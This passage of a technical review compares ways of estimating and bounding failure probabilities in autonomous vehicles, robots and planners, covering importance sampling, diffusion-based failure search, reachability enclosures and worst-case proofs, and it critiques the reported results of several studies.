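| F-16 | 0.000066 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The reference values came from 10 million ordinary runs, which for the pendulum would contain about 196 failures. The pendulum's reference value therefore has a typical error of 7%, so the learned proposal's actual error may be higher or lower than the 6% in the table, though it is still clearly an improvement over counting.

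The pendulum can fall left or right, and the cross-entropy method sampled only one side. Its estimates were about half the true value, with a spread of only about 5 percentage points between trials. Similar estimates from repeated trials are therefore no evidence that the sampler has found every way to fail.

Normalizing flows can represent more complicated proposals than a bell curve. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) searched for the proposal in the flow's simpler coordinates and tested this on simulated racing and aircraft ground-collision avoidance (*Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*). *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) describes several related methods, including NOFIS, which trains a series of flows on nested events, much as subset simulation draws samples for each event in turn.

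### Generating failures without estimating their probability

Corso and colleagues point out that finding a failure is a different task from finding the most likely failure or estimating the probability of failure. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues (2026), also treats searching for failures and estimating their probability as separate techniques. Several recent generative models only search for failures.

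Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models to generate sensor errors that make a car crash at an intersection (*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*). A diffusion model turns random noise into samples through many small steps. The software simulates the generated errors, keeps roughly the 10% that come closest to a collision, trains on them and repeats. In the rarest scenario, 707 million ordinary runs contained 1,028 collisions, or about 1.5 per million. After 16 hours of training, 21% of the model's samples caused a collision.

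In the other three scenarios, the share was between 0.5% and 1.6%. Coverage, the proportion of true failures that have a generated one nearby, ranged from 0.43 to 0.90 across the four scenarios. At 0.43, more than half of the true failures had no generated one nearby, which would be a serious weakness in a proposal distribution for importance sampling.

Even perfect coverage would not give the probability of failure. A model could generate leftward and rightward falls in exactly the right proportions, but those proportions would be the same whether the pendulum fell once in a hundred runs or once in a billion. Calculating the probability also requires the density that the model assigns to each sample, which determines the sample's weight.

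Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested two searches on a commercial truck's driving software. In the test, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while noise distorted its measured position. There were no collisions in 2,000 ordinary runs, which shows with 95% confidence only that the risk is below 0.15%. After training on 1,000 runs, a reinforcement-learning search caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 further runs, though it tended to repeat similar failures. A diffusion model called DiFS caused nine in 300, and these were more likely to occur under the assumed noise. (The original DiFS paper, *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), tested it on problems with up to 1,200 dimensions.)

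Warner and colleagues assumed bell-shaped sensor errors, with a size set by a safety specification rather than by measurements of the truck's sensors. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet the specification should be at least as safe as the simulation. This argument doesn't hold if real errors persist over time. If errors are independent, the chance that 20 in a row are all more than one standard deviation too high is about 10⁻¹⁶, but a slightly misaligned sensor could produce such a streak on every run. No sampling method would correct this mistake, because importance weighting estimates the probability under the assumed distribution, not the real one.

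The weights in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) have a similar limit. The method learns a joint distribution of inputs and system behaviour, then shifts it towards runs that score as more dangerous. Khandait and colleagues note that the learned distribution need not match the real system. A mismatch is acceptable in a search, because real simulations check the results, but weights relative to the learned distribution give the probability of failure only under that distribution.

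### Using a learned density to guide the simulator

An engineer can use a fast learned model to choose the runs and a trusted simulator to determine which of them fail. The *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) calls this multifidelity importance sampling. The estimated failure probability is unbiased if the distribution used to choose the runs gives some probability to every possible input. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (2026) divides the work between the fast model and the simulator in the same way.

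Importance sampling is especially simple in a noise-free system, because the starting state determines the whole run. The engineer finds the starting states that the network predicts will become unsafe, draws most new starting states from these, and runs each one in the simulator. Each run's weight is the real starting density divided by the proposal density, both of which are known exactly. Errors in the learned flow map or growth factor can waste runs, but they don't make the weights wrong.

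The earlier two-cell network for dx/dt = −x² shows why some starts must be sampled from outside the region a network marks as dangerous. With uniform starts on [0, 1], this network marks those above 0.72 as dangerous, but the real boundary is 2/3. If every sampled start comes from the marked region, every run fails and has a weight of 0.28, so the estimate is exactly 0.28 with a reported error of zero. The true risk is 1/3, because starts between 2/3 and 0.72 also fail.

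If half the starts are drawn from the marked region and half from the whole interval, starts above 0.72 have a weight of 0.4375 and make up 64% of the runs, so they contribute 0.28. Starts between 2/3 and 0.72 have a weight of 2 and make up 2.7% of the runs, so they contribute the missing 0.053.

*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) makes the correction explicit. It estimates the risk with the surrogate model, then adds the average difference between the real and predicted outcomes, estimated from runs of the system itself. In the example, this gives 0.28 + 0.053 = 0.333. The combined estimate is unbiased, but with any practical number of runs it will still miss a region that neither the model nor the sampler finds.

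For the ground robot's risk of 0.0000035, checking the dangerous starts that the network has found would take only a few hundred runs. If 80% of 400 runs drawn from them in the right proportions really ended in a collision, those starts would account for a risk of about 0.0000028, with a relative error of 2.5%. Ruling out a missed region would take far more runs. Without further assumptions, it would take about 860,000 ordinary runs, with no failures outside the region already found, to show with 95% confidence that the missing risk is below 0.0000035.

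## When is a probability more useful than a worst-case answer?

If a worst-case proof shows that a system is safe, there is no need to estimate a small probability of failure. But an attempt at such a proof can fail, either because the enclosure of the reachable states is too loose or because some allowed run ends in failure. In 2021, Meng and colleagues measured how loose the enclosures from several tools were. Experiments in 2022 and 2023 compared planners in crowded environments, where a completely safe route may not exist.

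### How loose the enclosures were

Meng and colleagues compared the area of each enclosure with that of the convex hull of sampled states. For the Van der Pol oscillator, the ratio grew from 1.97 to 5.30 for a tool called DryVR and from 1.76 to 2.81 for GSG. An enclosure with 5.30 times the hull's area is about 2.3 times as wide in each direction.

The gap was larger for the double integrator, which has a neural-network controller. Over the run, the relative area grew 32-fold with Verisig and 68-fold with ReachNN. Neither tool finished the ground robot or the tracking car within the six-hour limit. Sherlock finished both, but its relative volume grew 17-fold for the robot and 43-fold for the car. The sets that RPM computed from the learned network for the double integrator stayed smaller than the hull, which is possible because a curved set takes up less space than the hull around it.

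These figures make the density method look better than it is. RPM's sets describe only the trained network and include no margin for its errors, so they do not enclose the states of the true system. Verisig and ReachNN solve a harder problem, because they enclose every run of the controller and the physical equations together. They also advance the set one control step at a time and add slack at each step, whereas the learned network predicts the state at the chosen time directly from the starting state.

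The comparison with Sherlock is more direct because Sherlock and RPM analysed the same network. But Sherlock computes a separate range for each output, so its sets are boxes, and much of their excess volume may come from that shape.

Verisig and ReachNN could not analyse the original controller, so Meng and colleagues trained a substitute for each tool. Verisig's substitute differed from the original by less than 0.001 on test data, so the change probably had little effect. Meng and colleagues do not report the difference for ReachNN's substitute.

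The starting set was also large, at 4.5 by 2 units, and Verisig handled it only after it was split into smaller pieces. All the tools date from 2021 or earlier. Shen and Chou's 2026 software computed bounds on the positions of six quadrotors that were only 1.37 times the spread of sampled runs, though for a small range of starting conditions.

None of these volumes involves a probability. RPM's sets would be just as small if the network had never learned a density.

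### How much probability fits into a small volume

The density helps when an engineer is willing to leave out unlikely states. Meng and colleagues calculated how much probability lies in the densest parts of the ground robot's reachable set after one second. The table shows their lower bounds for two starting distributions with the same variance, 0.02, but different average headings.

| Volume kept, heading 0.2 radians | Probability held | Volume kept, heading 1.3 radians | Probability held |
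| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 57% | 6% | 61% |
| 3% | 89.8% | 11% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 98.1% | 48% | 98.5% |
| 13% | 99.95% | 83% | 99.95% |
| 24% | 99.99% | 97% | 99.99% |

The 3% figure is for a region that one run in ten may fall outside, which is far too many for most safety purposes. If the engineer can accept a risk of only 1 in 10,000, the region to keep clear takes up 24% of the volume for one heading and 97% for the other. In the second case, using the density saves almost no space, but it still gives the risk of hitting a particular obstacle.

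For a wider starting distribution, with variance 0.1, they report that 46% of the volume held at least 22% of the probability. If that region contains the densest states, this lower bound is very loose, because the densest 46% of the volume must hold at least 46% of the probability. The earlier figure for this distribution, 86% of the probability in 91% of the volume, has the same problem. The mismatch could also arise if the volumes covered only some of the state variables. The wider distribution is probably less concentrated, but these figures don't show by how much.

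### A planner with a risk limit

In 2022, Meng and colleagues used the learned density to plan routes for a simulated car and a hovercraft. Their planner works as follows:

1. Optimisation software plans a route to the goal and divides it into segments.
2. The network predicts where the vehicle could be along a segment, and the planner adds up the collision risks.
3. If the sum is above 0.0001, the planner tries small changes to the controls until it finds a segment below the limit.
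4. The software plans the rest of the route from the end of that segment, and the process repeats.

One comparison planner kept a fixed distance from obstacles. Another, the reachable-tube planner, rejected any segment on which the convex hull of the predicted states touched an obstacle. It is in effect the density-based planner with a risk limit of zero. Both use the same network and the same hull, so comparing them isolates fairly well what the density adds.

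The table shows the results for the car. The collision rate is an average over the routes that each planner found.

| Planner | Found a route | Collision rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No replanning, or a distance of 0.1 | about 1.00 | 0.09 to 0.11 |
| Distance of 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.000125 |
| Density, with a limit of 0.0001 | 0.94 | 0.000025 |
| Reachable tube, or a distance of 1.0 | 0.18 to 0.65 | similar to the density planner |

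The tube planner gave up many routes without a clear gain in safety. However, it did not cover the full worst case, because its tube was a hull of sampled predictions, which can miss reachable states.

Each vehicle had 20 test environments, but the car's success rates match fractions of 17 much better than fractions of 20. A rate of 0.94 is 16 out of 17, and 0.88 is 15 out of 17. If the results come from 17 environments, the density planner found a route in only one more than the planner that kept a distance of 0.2. Its lead over the tube planner is more convincing, at five environments or more. The hovercraft results followed a similar pattern.

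Meng and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the network has learned the motion and density perfectly, and that simulated runs follow the same distribution as real ones. They suggest fine-tuning the network on real data to reduce any mismatch between simulated and real runs.

### Crossing crowded streets

Lützow tested a planner that was required to keep the probability of collision at zero. The planner failed to find a route in 18 of 20 simulated environments, even though it was given the car's exact state and took almost three times as long per step as real-time driving allows. Safe routes may still have existed, because the solver can get stuck before finding one. But the result suggests that a planner needs some other rule for crowded streets.

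The Density Planner of Lützow and colleagues looks for the route with the least collision risk instead of setting a limit in advance. Its input is a map of how likely each place is to be occupied at each moment. It first optimises many routes from the average starting state, without using the density. For the best of these, it then predicts the motion and density from many possible starting states and adjusts the route to reduce the risk.

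They compared it with model predictive control, which planned one second ahead and replanned every tenth of a second. One version also kept the risk low throughout a 0.5-metre margin around its path. Another planner, the "oracle", was given the exact starting state and optimised the whole ten-second route at once. The table shows how often each planner failed in 50 simulated environments and 30 based on recorded traffic. In the biased tests, the car's heading sensor had a constant error.

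| Planner | Simulated | Simulated, biased | Recorded traffic | Recorded traffic, biased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Density Planner | 10% | 12% | 20% | 23% |
| Model predictive control | 22% | 50% | 53% | 70% |
| The same with a 0.5-metre margin | 74% | 76% | 60% | 63% |
| Oracle | 20% | not tested | 37% | not tested |

A run counted as a failure if the car ended more than 4.5 metres from the goal, broke a limit such as the edge of the road, or had a collision-risk score above 10. The score is a penalty, not a probability. A car that stopped safely but too far from the goal therefore failed, while one that reached the goal could pass despite a fairly high collision risk.

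In the simulated environments with exact measurements, the Density Planner's successful routes were riskier than those of the other planners. Its risk score averaged 1.28 above the best in each environment, compared with 0.47 for model predictive control and 0.57 for the version with a margin. These averages leave out failures, so a planner that fails in difficult environments looks safer than it would if they were counted. In one crowded example, the Density Planner's route hit an obstacle that model predictive control narrowly passed. Lützow suggests that an inaccurate density prediction may have caused the collision.

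It's hard to tell how much of the Density Planner's success came from the density. Model predictive control planned only one second ahead, while the Density Planner planned the whole route, taking an average of 131 seconds before setting off. The oracle also planned the whole route, but its solver found a solution from only about a third of its initial guesses. A cleaner test would compare the Density Planner with its own first stage, which uses no density.

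The traffic data came from drone recordings of three German intersections. The planned car was simulated, so the recorded road users could not react to it. The forecasts were also unrealistically good, because Lützow and colleagues centred them on each road user's recorded position and added uncertainty. A real car would have to predict those positions itself, and with the current planning time, it would need to predict them more than two minutes ahead.

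### The case for a probability

For physical machines that use AI models, such as self-driving cars and household robots, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* that engineers should prove that the risk is below a stated limit instead of trying to rule out every failure. They argue that worst-case proofs for these machines take too much computation and give overly cautious answers. As far as they know, nobody has shown that a self-driving car will never crash in real traffic.

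A risk limit also allows gradual progress, because a developer can prove a modest limit first and lower it as the system improves. Making failures rarer isn't enough for a worst-case proof, which must rule them out. He and colleagues cite existing limits of one in a billion per flight hour for aircraft and one in 10,000 per item for robots that handle objects.

Probabilities are also useful for ranking options when none is completely safe. Suppose a drone could collide with something on either of two routes. A worst-case check rejects both, but if the risks are 1 in 100 and 1 in a million, the second route is clearly safer. If a learned density makes both estimates three times too low, the ranking is still correct. Errors that differ between the routes could reverse it, especially when the risks are close.

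Worst-case methods can rank routes too, by how much disturbance each can withstand. Suppose one route is safe in northerly gusts of up to 12 metres per second, and the other in westerly gusts of up to 15. The second has the larger margin, which can be calculated without knowing the distribution of the wind. But if strong westerly gusts are common and northerly ones are rare, the second route is more dangerous.

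A more serious difficulty is showing that the limit holds. The handling robot would have to handle about 30,000 items without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it meets its limit. The aircraft would need three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one plane. For limits as strict as the aircraft's, the evidence has to come from a model of the system as well as from testing.

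He and colleagues say probabilistic proofs are as reliable as worst-case proofs and almost as feasible as simulation, which seems too optimistic. They criticise simulation because the simulated machine and its surroundings differ from the real ones, but a probabilistic proof has the same problem unless it uses data from real runs or a justified limit on that difference.

### The case for the worst case

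A low probability offers little protection against someone who is looking for a failure. In the earlier example, dx/dt = −x², the risk was 1/9 when slow starts were more common. An adversary who can choose the start will pick one above 2/3, and the system will then fail every time.

Computer security is the clearest case where a worst-case answer is more useful. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification. For example, the proof could cover which systems an AI agent can operate in or which files a process can read. It holds under all conditions within its assumptions, so it can rule out a whole class of vulnerabilities, whereas patching removes them one at a time. *AI Security Priorities* accepts that verification can't remove every risk, but argues that AI coding agents could make it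 practical for many more components, since the main obstacle has been the amount of expert labour.

Supporters of probabilistic limits can answer that some adversaries are constrained. No car is safe from every action of another driver, who could always ram it, so one supporter and his colleagues suggest using laws, regulations and expert knowledge to define the "reasonable worst cases". This works better for ordinary drivers than for attackers, who have no reason to stay within those cases.

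Worst-case analysis is also the natural choice when nobody can justify a particular starting distribution. Suppose an engineer knows only which starts are possible, and the system is noise-free. The highest possible risk is then 1 if any start leads to failure, because the distribution could always pick that start, and 0 otherwise. An exact worst-case check gives the same information. Partial knowledge, such as a known average or an ambiguity set around an estimated distribution, can give a bound between 0 and 1.

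A risk that may look negligible for a single trip also adds up over many trips. If the 2022 planner's collision rate of 0.000025 applied to a million trips a day, there would be about 25 collisions daily. That rate is far too high where even one failure would be unacceptable.

*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) adds that probabilistic guarantees can miss rare events and are hard to combine with proofs about traditional software. For example, a proof that a braking program is safe may assume that a camera network never misplaces a pedestrian by more than half a metre. Suppose the network stays within this limit in 99.9% of images, and its mistakes are independent. Over ten seconds at 30 images per second, there is a 26% chance that at least one image breaks the assumption. The proof then no longer applies to that run, although the braking program may still avoid a collision.

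But a worst-case proof doesn't remove all risk either, because its assumptions can fail. Suppose a proof covers every wind speed up to 10 metres per second, and the wind is stronger than this on 2% of flights. The risk could be as high as 2%. A valid bound of 0.1% on the risk over all winds would give passengers a stronger guarantee, even though it allows some failures.

### How proposals for safe AI rank the two

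A similar disagreement has arisen over AI systems in general. In 2024, researchers proposed a family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI, which requires a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a proof. The guarantees are quantitative, and He and colleagues note that they can include an upper bound on the probability of harm, so the approach does not require a proof that harm is impossible.

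He and colleagues agree with the goal but consider methods that rely on intermediate models, such as reachable sets, too conservative. They would describe the uncertain environment by a distribution and use statistical methods to bound the risk directly. Both proposals accept a limit on probability as the guarantee, but they differ in how to obtain it.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats formal verification as a special case of quantitative assurance that gives a 100% guarantee under stated assumptions. This is correct when both guarantees cover the same conditions, because if no allowed run can fail, the probability of failure is zero for every distribution over those runs. In the wind example, the probabilistic bound was stronger only because it covered winds that the proof left out.

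The consensus document also concluded in 2025 that neither approach could yet give strong assurance about how frontier AI systems behave. It considered verification of AI-written code and containment measures as well. The specification for those can be precise, such as a list of permitted actions, but no comparable list of states defines harm from a general-purpose AI model.

### Using both

Engineers can combine probabilities and worst-case values in one analysis. He and colleagues suggest using distributions for natural variables, such as the weather, and worst-case values for adversarial ones. The result is the highest probability of failure that the adversary can cause. For example, suppose an object slows according to dx/dt = −ax², the starting value of x is uniformly distributed on [0, 1], and an adversary can set a anywhere between 0.8 and 1. The probability that x is at least 0.4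 at t = 1 is highest when a = 0.8, where it is about 0.41. The calculation doesn't need a distribution for a.

An engineer can also prove safety under common conditions and estimate how often conditions are worse. In the wind example, the engineer then only has to estimate how often the wind exceeds 10 metres per second. Doing that from weather records is much easier than estimating the rate of a rare crash from test flights. If the 2% bound is too high, the engineer can try to extend the proof to stronger winds or simulate flights only in those winds.

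The same approach works for starting states. If a worst-case tool proves that every start below 0.6 is safe for dx/dt = −x², the risk with uniform starts is at most 0.4. We can then run all the simulations from starts above 0.6, where about five in six will fail. Multiplying 0.4 by 5/6 gives the true risk, 1/3.

In a vehicle that has to keep moving, a planner can use probabilities to choose between routes while a worst-case method checks that an emergency stop is always available. Lützow notes that stopping is often preferable to accepting a collision risk, but that some situations leave no risk-free option. In those situations, only a probability or some other measure of severity can guide the choice.

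### What each method assumes and guarantees

Unless otherwise noted, the last column of the table gives the largest number of state variables in the tests covered so far. A problem with more state variables is not always harder, because difficulty also depends on the starting ranges and the length of the runs.

| Method | Main assumptions | What it guarantees | Dimensions reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
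| Set propagation | Known equations, bounded starts and disturbances | No allowed run leaves the enclosure | 12 in ARCH-COMP, 72 in an easier test |
| Hamilton–Jacobi on a grid | Known equations, bounded disturbances | Finds where control can prevent failure, up to numerical error | About 5 |
| Learned value function | Known equations, bounded disturbances | Nothing without further checks; sampling can add a statistical guarantee | 9; 2 with a worst-case proof |
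| Density network of Meng and colleagues | No noise during the run, known starting distribution, divergence available | No bound for the real system | 16 for density, 4 for the probability of an unsafe state |
| Density network with an error network | Known equations and noise strength | Bounds the density error if the second network is accurate enough | 2 nonlinear, 10 linear |
| Barrier certificates from sum-of-squares programming | Known polynomial dynamics, known starting point, distribution or moments | Upper bound on the chance of ever entering the unsafe set | 4 |
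| Holdout test | Independent runs from the distribution that applies in use | With stated confidence, a limit on the violation probability | 6 in tests; no limit in principle |
| Surrogate with conformal margins | Calibration runs, and a limit on any change in distribution | A new run stays in the enlarged set with a stated average probability | 12 |
| Wasserstein ambiguity sets | Known dynamics, samples of starts and noise | With stated confidence, a risk limit for every distribution in the set | 6 |
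| Importance sampling | A simulator and a known disturbance distribution | An unbiased estimate if the sampler can reach every failure, though it may miss some in practice | 1,200 random inputs per run |
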